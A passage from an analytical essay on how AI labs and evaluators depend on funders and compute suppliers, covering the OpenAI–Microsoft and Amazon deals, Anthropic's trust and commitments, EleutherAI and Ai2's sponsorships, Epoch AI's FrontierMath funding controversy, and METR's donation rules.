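The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the published terms, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did Mary Jo Foley, who has covered Microsoft for decades, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

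The AGI provisions probably no longer matter commercially, but one small part may survive. Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not mention these methods in its April announcement, so AGI may still affect how long Microsoft can use them.

It is hard to know how much protection the public lost. The clause restricted Microsoft but did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI itself. To use it, the board would have had to cut off the company's largest investor and risk another confrontation like the one in November 2023. The fixed dates that replaced it also avoid years of argument over a vague definition. But the clause was the only one of these terms that treated AGI as something no single company should be able to buy, and the new dates are ordinary commercial deadlines.

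The April agreement also adds a cap on the total revenue OpenAI has to share with Microsoft. The companies have not published the amount. Whatever OpenAI saves stays in the company and benefits all its shareholders, whereas under the 2019 cap the excess went to the nonprofit.

### Amazon's $50 billion

Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier, and that having several gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty". But OpenAI's second big supplier soon wanted conditions too.

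In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's announcement, the companies enlarged their $38 billion contract by $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts (companies often measure data centres by electricity use) of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chips. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents in businesses, and Amazon would get customised models for its own products.

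Amazon had to buy the first $15 billion of shares on 31 March, subject to standard closing conditions. According to the securities filing, Amazon could buy some or all of the other $35 billion of shares early, but it had to buy whatever was left once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The companies blacked out the milestones in the public version.

Amazon's commitment to invest would end immediately if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ended. Under that agreement, OpenAI supplies models to Amazon and its cloud customers. Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI failed to meet other conditions, including some about their commercial agreements that the companies also redacted. A serious dispute over cloud services could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $35 billion in investment. Amazon also did not have to buy the shares while OpenAI had a deal to sell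 itself to someone else.

This risk did not last long, as Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July. It paid the $15 billion in the first quarter, according to the quarterly report quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, citing Amazon's next filing, reported that Amazon bought another $13.7 billion of shares in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the quarter ended. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) put Amazon's stake in OpenAI at about 5%.

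None of these accounts explains which condition led to the payments. It can't have been a listing, because OpenAI had not gone public. If OpenAI had met the milestones, Amazon would normally have had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but it bought them in at least two parts. Amazon most likely chose to buy at least the first part early, but a legal limit may have restricted how many shares it could buy at once, or the blacked-out text may contain an exception.

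Amazon can no longer use unpaid investment as leverage, but OpenAI's commitments to Amazon will last for years. OpenAI has committed to spending $138 billion with AWS, nearly three times what Amazon invested. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair estimated that this could bring AWS about $17 billion a year, GeekWire reported. They also called OpenAI's use of Trainium a meaningful endorsement of Amazon's chips. In 2016 Altman had left Amazon partly because it wanted marketing commitments. Ten years later he gave it much more valuable publicity by publicly placing a huge order for a chip it was trying to establish.

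### What a second supplier changed

Amazon's deal helped OpenAI loosen its ties to Microsoft. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft said that its terms had not changed and that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models. A stateless request is a single question and answer, with no memory carried over to the next. Amazon was building a "stateful" service, in which AI agents keep track of long tasks. The companies were dividing OpenAI's business by this distinction, which would have been difficult to maintain as more customers moved from single questions to agents.

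Two months later Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. New products would still appear on Azure first, unless Microsoft couldn't support them and chose not to. Foley thought this mostly formalized what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both Amazon and Google by then. Microsoft had suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue. In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

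Microsoft had other reasons to be flexible. It was working with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and one analyst told Foley that the new terms might ease regulators' concerns about lock-in. Microsoft had also become heavily dependent on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil, so Microsoft would hurt itself by cutting OpenAI off.

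Using several suppliers therefore seems to protect a lab quite well against a veto or an exclusivity clause from any one of them, but it does much less to relieve the pressure to make money. OpenAI has promised to spend a combined $388 billion with Microsoft and Amazon. That is about 19 times its 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion, and far more than the $100 million revenue target of 2022. Its revenue is growing quickly and it will spread the spending over many years, but it can only keep these promises by selling a great deal more or by finding new investors.

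Switching is also hard, even with several suppliers, because engineers have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, and their work for Trainium is of limited use on Nvidia's GPUs. In a dispute, OpenAI could move some of its computing away from Amazon, but it would still owe Amazon for the capacity and would have to find 2 gigawatts of other chips.

### Anthropic's suppliers and its trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a useful comparison because it was never a nonprofit. It began as a public benefit corporation and tried to protect its mission by deciding in advance who would choose its directors.

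Anthropic sought to protect its mission through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the Trust was to have five trustees and initially elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised certain amounts of money. Anthropic's fundraising was therefore supposed to give the trustees more power, whereas each new Microsoft investment in OpenAI had given Microsoft more commercial rights.

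The papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock market listing show that the founders hold a special Class F share and, together with employees, can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, with the Trust taking over afterwards. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This arrangement protects Anthropic from its suppliers fairly well, but it offers less protection if the founders themselves put growth ahead of the mission.

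Anthropic's suppliers have invested a lot of money for little voting power. Amazon limits its stake to 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). It also bought $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026 (Newsquawk, *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*).

The suppliers' money still comes with conditions. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Anthropic blacked out the targets. If it delayed a product for safety reasons, it might miss a revenue target and have to wait for Google's money, or lose it, even if nobody at Google voted against the delay.

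Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, has made it an unusual loan. Anthropic receives no cash but can pay up to $42 billion in rent for the chips with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.9 billion at 13%. Anthropic can use the chips now without spending cash, but it will owe more if revenue is slow to arrive.

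Anthropic's total commitments are even larger than OpenAI's to Microsoft and Amazon. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in the October filing. In November Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments.

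## Labs that stayed nonprofit: EleutherAI and Ai2

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, EleutherAI and Ai2 have trained language models on other companies' machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for chips by selling shares and by committing to spend many times what they earn. As nonprofits, EleutherAI and Ai2 had no shares to sell, and instead offered sponsors public credit and models that the sponsors and anyone else could use. This got them some compute, though only a tiny fraction of what the largest labs have.

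### A loud thank-you to CoreWeave

EleutherAI began in July 2020 on Discord, a group chat service, among volunteers who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, already had free access to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, through a programme for researchers. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers can apply to this programme for free use of clusters of more than 1,000 TPU devices.

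Google let EleutherAI use its chips for free, but the chips limited EleutherAI's choice of software. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI recalled that it had to use TensorFlow, Google's toolkit for neural networks, plus an obscure add-on for very large models that one of the main programmers openly hated. Microsoft had asked OpenAI to try its toolkit in 2016, but Google didn't need to make such a request because no other toolkit worked well enough on its chips at the time.

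On 2 January 2021, EleutherAI announced a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave. Stella Biderman, who now runs EleutherAI, explained the terms on its Discord server. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, and EleutherAI would say "thank you" very loudly, distill the model (train a smaller, cheaper-to-run model to imitate it) and publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI had already planned to distill and publish the model, so the deal added only the obligation to thank CoreWeave.

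EleutherAI's promise to thank CoreWeave was a kind of promotion clause, and Musk had felt nauseous when he read one in Microsoft's proposed 2016 deal with OpenAI. But Microsoft had wanted OpenAI to recommend its products to other researchers, whereas EleutherAI promised only to thank CoreWeave. EleutherAI also announced this promise before it had received much from the company, so anyone who later heard the thanks could take the deal into account. It was a six-month-old group of volunteers and had less of a reputation to protect than OpenAI.

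Biderman wrote that CoreWeave was excited about open-source code and about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 a few months earlier. CoreWeave could not offer GPT-3 but could rent GPUs to customers who wanted to run an open alternative.

EleutherAI soon ran into the problem that had worried OpenAI's researchers in 2016, when they asked for guaranteed capacity. A global chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's hardware, and the volunteers were still waiting for it in July 2021. In the meantime, they used their spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest in size. Having a second supplier therefore helped EleutherAI even though it had no dispute with CoreWeave.

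The deal eventually produced GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the largest GPT-3. EleutherAI announced it in February 2022 and thanked "our friends at CoreWeave". The model was the largest open-source language model in the world for a time.

CoreWeave (2022) announced on 2 February that it was offering the model on GooseAI, a paid service it was launching that day with the company behind NovelAI, a writing tool. The free weights came out a week later, on 9 February. CoreWeave also used the announcement to advertise savings of over 70% to customers who switched from better-known services, and to say that the model was trained on its cluster. Biderman had not listed the week's head start among the terms, so the two sides may have agreed on it later. It was a small privilege compared with the year of exclusive rights that Microsoft got in 2019, because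 any competitor could offer the same model once the weights were out.

CoreWeave probably got all this cheaply. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and EleutherAI used about 400 billion tokens. If each GPU performed 120 trillion operations a second, a good rate for the A100 chips CoreWeave supplied, the run took about 110,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $220,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

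The final run is only part of the work. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. If that was true of GPT-NeoX-20B, the whole project would have cost about $1.2 million at the same price, still far less than Microsoft's $50 million discount for OpenAI.

### Several sponsors instead of one

EleutherAI's volunteers had free chips but not enough time. Many core members left for jobs or started their own organisations, and EleutherAI concluded that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour week. In early 2023 it became a nonprofit institute, with more than 20 regular contributors working full-time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the institute's backers as the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the cloud companies CoreWeave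 and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Shivanshu Purohit, EleutherAI's chief engineer, told The NonProfit Times that becoming a nonprofit had allowed it to accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

Having several sponsors makes a lab more independent only if they provide similar things, because a sponsor has less leverage when the others can replace its contribution. Lambda could supply GPUs if CoreWeave stopped, but a lab can't pay salaries with GPUs, so one with two cloud sponsors and a single source of cash still depends heavily on whoever provides the cash.

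EleutherAI's sponsors may also have shared an interest in open models. Stability AI and Hugging Face built their businesses around them, and CoreWeave earned money when people ran them. If EleutherAI had decided a model was too dangerous to publish, it might have disappointed several sponsors at once. The sponsors all came from the technology industry, so a bad year for AI companies could have hurt most of them together.

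EleutherAI's funding was more varied two years later. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, Sara Herschander's February 2025 article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, names two grant-making organisations, Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, as funders alongside Hugging Face and Stability AI. The two foundations didn't need EleutherAI's models to sell anything, but they had a different worry, which Biderman had often heard when asking foundations for money: "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

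Biderman had already turned down a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its nonprofit status. According to Herschander, this was more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget, so the budget was below about $3.3 million. OpenAI's founders had faced much the same choice and decided that donations couldn't fund their work. Biderman could refuse more easily because EleutherAI was no longer trying to build ever-larger models, but her decision makes it harder for the lab to keep staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away employees at three or four times their EleutherAI pay.

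EleutherAI has also used public supercomputers. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, describes a grant of computing time on Summit and Frontier, two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. EleutherAI shared the grant with Mila, a Canadian institute, and LAION, a German nonprofit, and taught the laboratory's staff about language models while working there. Biderman called it the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer and asked senators to pay for more. At the time, no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

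Frontier runs on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. EleutherAI has therefore trained models on hardware from three makers. This makes it unusually independent for such a small lab, but it required extra work from its engineers.

EleutherAI has since reduced its need for compute by shifting its research to questions such as how models learn and how to test them. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained large models only because researchers had none to study, and that other groups were now publishing them. That explanation is plausible, but a lab with a budget of around $3 million could not have kept up with the largest models anyway. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, plus about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

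### Half from the government, half from Nvidia

Ai2's founder, Paul Allen, funded it through his company Vulcan, and his estate later took over, so for years Ai2 needed sponsors much less than EleutherAI did. In August 2025, however, Ai2 won $152 million for a five-year project to build open models for scientists, with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia.

GeekWire reported that Nvidia would supply servers with some of its newest chips (HGX B300 systems) and software for running AI on them. At least a large part of the $77 million is therefore in kind, and probably costs Nvidia much less than its stated value. Ai2 may still get nearly the full value, because it planned to spend most of the project's funding on compute and would probably have bought Nvidia chips anyway. Ai2 shares the award with research teams at four universities.

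NSF promised "a fully open suite of advanced AI models" but did not define "fully open" in its announcement. Ai2 usually releases a model's training data, code and evaluation tools along with its weights, so that other researchers can retrain the model as well as run it. If the project follows that practice, Nvidia will have no more right to the results than its competitors do.

Nvidia can accept this because it mainly sells chips, and people need chips to run open models. CoreWeave was in much the same position when it asked EleutherAI to publish its weights. Microsoft wanted to sell access to OpenAI's models, and a free version would have undercut that business. These different terms probably reflect each sponsor's business more than its generosity.

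Public money also strengthened Ai2's position. NSF funded the project as national research infrastructure, so Nvidia could hardly have asked for exclusive rights or kept its contribution secret. Ai2 did not have to rely entirely on Nvidia, although Nvidia still provided half the funding.

But the government has its own aims. Ai2's award is a cooperative agreement, which US agencies use instead of an ordinary grant when they expect to be closely involved in the work. NSF presented the project as part of the White House's AI Action Plan, and said that leading open models would "enhance America's global AI dominance". For now, that goal fits well with Ai2's wish to publish everything. If a later administration decided that open models helped foreign competitors more than American scientists, NSF might object to Ai2's open releases.

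The new machines came online in May 2026, about nine months after the award. Cirrascale, a cloud company, runs them with Ai2. The project had already contributed to several releases, including Molmo 2, which works with images and video. Ai2 says the 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests. The first major model for science was due about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027.

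### The people who left Ai2

By the time the machines were running, many of the people who might have used them had gone to Microsoft. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, announced his departure in March 2026. GeekWire asked board chair Bill Hilf why Farhadi could not do the research he wanted at Ai2. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping up with big technology companies was the best use of donations.

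Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the leaders of both the NSF project and Ai2's Olmo language models, spoke on a panel with Jensen Huang at Nvidia's conference that month. A week later, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that she was joining Microsoft too. GeekWire found that at least ten people had left Ai2 for Microsoft by May, including the core of the Olmo team. Noah Smith, who leads the NSF project, stayed at Ai2.

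Microsoft had no contract that gave it power over Ai2, but researchers still left the institute for Microsoft. Microsoft could offer them far more compute than Ai2 had, even with the institute's new $152 million project. OpenAI's staff had only threatened to make the same move in November 2023.

Ai2's main funder may also have contributed to the departures. The Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Paul Allen's instructions, now provides most of the institute's support. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with money for specific proposals, and would probably favor practical uses of AI over building open models. They thought this helped explain why the model-builders had left. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission "remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy.

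If the anonymous accounts are right, a friendly foundation has changed Ai2's research more than Nvidia has. An annual budget lets a lab choose its own questions, whereas a funder that approves each proposal can steer the lab by rejecting some, even if it has no commercial interest in the results. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded, so the effects may only become clear in 2027.

Ai2 has been looking for other support. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will extend NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, to project the climate 5 to 50 years ahead, and will publish the training code. About three quarters of the gift is cash, which Ai2 can spend on staff or on another company's machines unless Google has set limits. The project also suits a funder that prefers practical uses of AI.

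Ai2's job advertisement for a Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation, suggests that the institute expects to make more such deals. Ai2 wants someone who can work out what each side "would actually get" and is as willing to recommend turning a partner down as accepting one. Peter Clark remained interim chief executive until at least August, so Ai2 has been rethinking its partnerships without a permanent leader.

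### How the two labs compare

| | EleutherAI | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 full- and part-time staff; a budget below about $3.3 million around early 2025 | About 200 people in March 2026; the NSF project alone averages $30 million a year |
| Hardware | Chips from Google, Nvidia and AMD at different times | Nvidia chips and software for the NSF project |
| Publishing | Does its research in public; CoreWeave required open weights | Publishes weights, data and code; NSF expects "fully open" models |
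| Most serious loss | A funder that pays salaries | The Allen fund's support for model-building |

EleutherAI has a protection against secrecy that most labs could not easily copy. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe in *EleutherAI* how the group does its research entirely in public, so that anyone can watch and contribute at every stage. By the time a sponsor asked to delay an awkward result, outsiders would already have seen the work. Ai2 has a strong record of openness, but it mostly publishes when a project is ready, so a sponsor would have more opportunity to object before publication.

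Ai2 depends more than EleutherAI on a single chip maker, Nvidia, at least for its largest project. This matters less than it would if Ai2 rented the machines, because the chips Nvidia has already delivered will keep working if Nvidia ends its support. However, Ai2 has not published who owns the chips, and it would eventually need new ones. EleutherAI could more easily switch to another maker's chips, but it has much less money to pay for them if nobody offers them for free.

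### What open labs can do with less compute

The NSF project's $30 million a year has to cover staff at several institutions as well as machines. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than 1,600 times as much. If half of that went to research and training, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of the project's annual budget on them about every 11 hours.

People at Ai2 have disagreed about what this means for their models. In an interview published by Ai2 (2026), Clark said that its projects show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models until leaving in 2026, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that they are "obviously" far from the frontier in performance, even compared with other models of the same size. Lambert is more convincing, since he helped build the models and is very proud of them. The gap is also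 growing in post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, where Lambert thinks fully open methods are about as far behind as they have ever been.

Lambert still considers the work influential, and there is good evidence that it is. In 2024 Ai2's Tülu 3 project named and published reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Other labs have since used it widely to train reasoning models. A small lab can contribute this way because a good idea may prove useful on a mid-sized model, and larger labs can then apply it with more compute.

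Open labs can also support research that closed models don't allow. Biderman told the Senate forum that anyone can search EleutherAI's training data to check whether a model is repeating something from it or producing something new. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, come with copies saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a model acquires an ability. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, a newer set of the same kind with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five are much smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. Researchers need models that differ in only one respect for these experiments, and each extra training run costs more with a larger model.

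Small models are much less useful for finding out what the most advanced ones can do. Some abilities appear only with more training, and a company's newest model may have flaws that come from its own data or methods. To find them, outside researchers have to test that model, and they need the company's permission to test anything beyond the version on sale.

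## Evaluators and benchmark makers: secrecy clauses and refused payments

Organisations that test AI models have a more delicate problem than Ai2 or EleutherAI, whose open models anyone can download and check. Someone who reads that a model solved a quarter of a difficult test mostly has to trust whoever ran the test, including that they would have published a bad result just as readily. But the companies with the most to gain from a good result also own the models and have most of the money.

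A good benchmark has to stay partly secret. If its questions appear online, companies may train on them, even by accident, and their models can then repeat answers they have seen. Outsiders therefore often can't inspect the problems behind a score. The secrecy also makes it easier to hide who paid for the problems and who has a copy.

### The sponsor of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a program can check the answer. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Nat Friedman, who also backed EleutherAI, had paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

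OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it received the statements and solutions to most of them, so it could study those before its models were tested. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and got permission about six weeks later, shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. In the presentation, OpenAI reported that o3 scored just over 25% on Epoch's benchmark. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say who owned the problems or had access to them.

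The secrecy terms in Microsoft's 2016 draft covered the details of a partnership that both companies planned to announce. Epoch had agreed to keep the existence of its own partnership secret, which is a much bigger concession for an evaluator. Readers can allow for a sponsor they know about, even if disclosure doesn't fully restore their trust.

More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential, and many did not know that an AI company was paying. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a complaint described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused to help OpenAI, or at least asked it for more money than they would ask of a nonprofit.

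When an Epoch contractor made this complaint public in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. Days later, Epoch clarified that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two statements are compatible if Epoch could say that a company was the sponsor but not which one.

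In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla acknowledged that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. The contract therefore explains why the mathematicians were not told OpenAI's name, but Epoch was responsible for not telling them that an AI company was involved.

Besiroglu also wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" and that openness with contributors should have been non-negotiable. It is unclear whether Epoch could have got better terms. It had already looked elsewhere for money, which suggests a weak position, but OpenAI wanted a benchmark that other people would take seriously, and it needed a maker they trusted for that.

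### What the 25% score was worth

The affair immediately cast doubt on o3's result. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, Meyer (2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation and demanded to know whether the company had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally.

Putting the promise in writing would still have left a gap, because it covered only training. A company can also raise its score without training on the problems, by running the benchmark on many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all", but nobody outside OpenAI could check his claim.

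Epoch's main safeguard was a held-out set of problems for testing models independently. Besiroglu initially wrote as if this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it and could not vouch for the 25% score until it had run its own test. He personally thought the score was legitimate. According to Montti in Search Engine Journal, Glazer promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the held-out problems and that the test would be "airtight".

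It then emerged that OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems, though not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He was right that the held-out set could not rule out cheating, but cheating would have taken a deliberate and fairly expensive effort. The set therefore still offered some protection against a company that was merely careless with the solutions it had to the other problems.

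Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. This was wrong, at least for the public version. Epoch tested o3 after its release in April 2025, and it scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

The two tests differed in several ways, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model, tuned for product use, and ran with less compute. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* also quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had optimised the public model for speed and practical use.

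OpenAI had run its own test without Epoch's involvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software and an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of those problems were still in the larger set, those answers alone would have given a score above 15%. The model, the compute or the software probably accounts for the rest. Epoch's test therefore neither confirmed nor refuted OpenAI's figure for the December model.

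Epoch has since looked for signs of cheating in newer models. If OpenAI had trained on its copy of the benchmark, its models should do better on problems whose solutions it has than on those whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate scores for the two groups. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a later set of especially difficult problems.

| Problems | What OpenAI has | Number | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
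|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Statements and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | Statements only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Statements and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | Neither | 20 | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction cheating would produce, but with so few held-out problems, a gap smaller than about 15 points could plausibly be due to chance, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage.

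The Tier 4 results are more reassuring. OpenAI doesn't have even the statements of the held-out problems, so Romer's objection doesn't apply, and the model did better on these than on the problems OpenAI has. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out problems, solving 50% of them and 18% of the others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting". These models came a year or more after the o3 announcement, so their results are only weak evidence about o3.

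The benchmark also had errors that seem unrelated to its sponsor. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after addressing errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Both of o3's scores came from the older version, so either could be somewhat wrong even if everyone behaved honestly.

OpenAI's privileged access also hurt the company. Epoch AI acknowledged that the arrangement had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's own models. If the 25% score was real, OpenAI's funding of the test made an impressive result harder to believe.

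### Epoch AI's rules today

Epoch still works for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two projects for OpenAI in 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on a newer benchmark. It also lists projects for Google DeepMind in 2026, xAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2024. But most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026.

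Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks itself six questions:

- Will the partner make important decisions that affect the course of AI?
- Will the project lead to a deeper understanding of AI?
- Will Epoch release the work publicly?
- Will Epoch have full editorial independence over anything it can publish?
- Can it learn from the partner?
- Is it getting a good deal?

These are considerations rather than strict conditions. For example, Epoch says it prioritises public work, but makes exceptions for sensitive government projects. Editorial independence also applies only to "publishable outputs", so its scope depends on what a contract allows Epoch to publish.

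Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its partners. Microsoft, by contrast, subsidised OpenAI in 2016. Epoch spends any profit mainly on its public research. Charging full price means that it owes its client no favour, but it would also be reluctant to lose a well-paid contract.

The most direct response to the FrontierMath affair came from Epoch, which committed to disclose "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". In 2025 it promised to tell all contributors about these agreements before they take part, and not to release a benchmark without naming its funders. If Epoch had followed these rules in 2024, it would have had to postpone FrontierMath until OpenAI agreed to disclose its funding, or find another sponsor.

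Epoch publishes the size of most of its large donations but not what companies pay for their projects, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. So readers can see that OpenAI is a client, but not how much Epoch would lose if OpenAI left. Epoch also invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it may gain when the companies it evaluates do well. Epoch argues that these gains would come when its work mattered most.

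One contract shows the new approach working. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate its Grok 4 model and also provided compute credits. Epoch AI says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept complete editorial independence. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4. This is a single case, but the score was probably too low to be useful to xAI as advertising.

Epoch also changed the design of its next benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes research problems that nobody had solved when it was released, so there were no solutions for a sponsor to see in advance. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot. Companies can pay for the programs that check proposed answers, but Epoch has committed to offering them to everyone on the same terms, and buyers must report any success. OpenAI's 2026 payment was for one of these programs, so the company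 is again helping to fund an Epoch benchmark, this time without exclusive access.

This design would not suit every benchmark. Most tests need known answers, and someone has to keep those answers secret.

### What METR refuses and what it uses

METR, which evaluates whether AI agents could cause serious harm, has chosen not to take any money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, with a small additional income from advising the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

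METR does accept in-kind support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, so it can run the models without paying the usual charge for each piece of text. METR calls the tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It doesn't put a value on them, so outsiders can't tell how much it would cost to replace them.

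METR's rules on donations from companies' employees have become much stricter. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, it said it was open to gifts from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was generous, since few people would have called METR independent of a company whose employees provided 40% of its budget.

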